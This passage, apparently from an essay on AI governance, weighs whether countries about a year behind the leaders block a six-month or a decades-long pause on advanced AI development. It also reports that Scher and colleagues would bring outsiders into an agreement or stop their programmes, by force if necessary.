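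Both sides are right, but about pauses of different lengths. Russia, India and South Korea appear to be about a year behind, so they give the leaders no reason to refuse a six-month pause. They are an obstacle to a pause of five or ten years, but racing would not solve that problem. Even if the leaders stayed ahead, an outsider could still reach dangerous capabilities later by following them, and would do so sooner if the leaders kept publishing better methods. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, would therefore bring the outsiders into the agreement or stop their programmes, by force if necessary.
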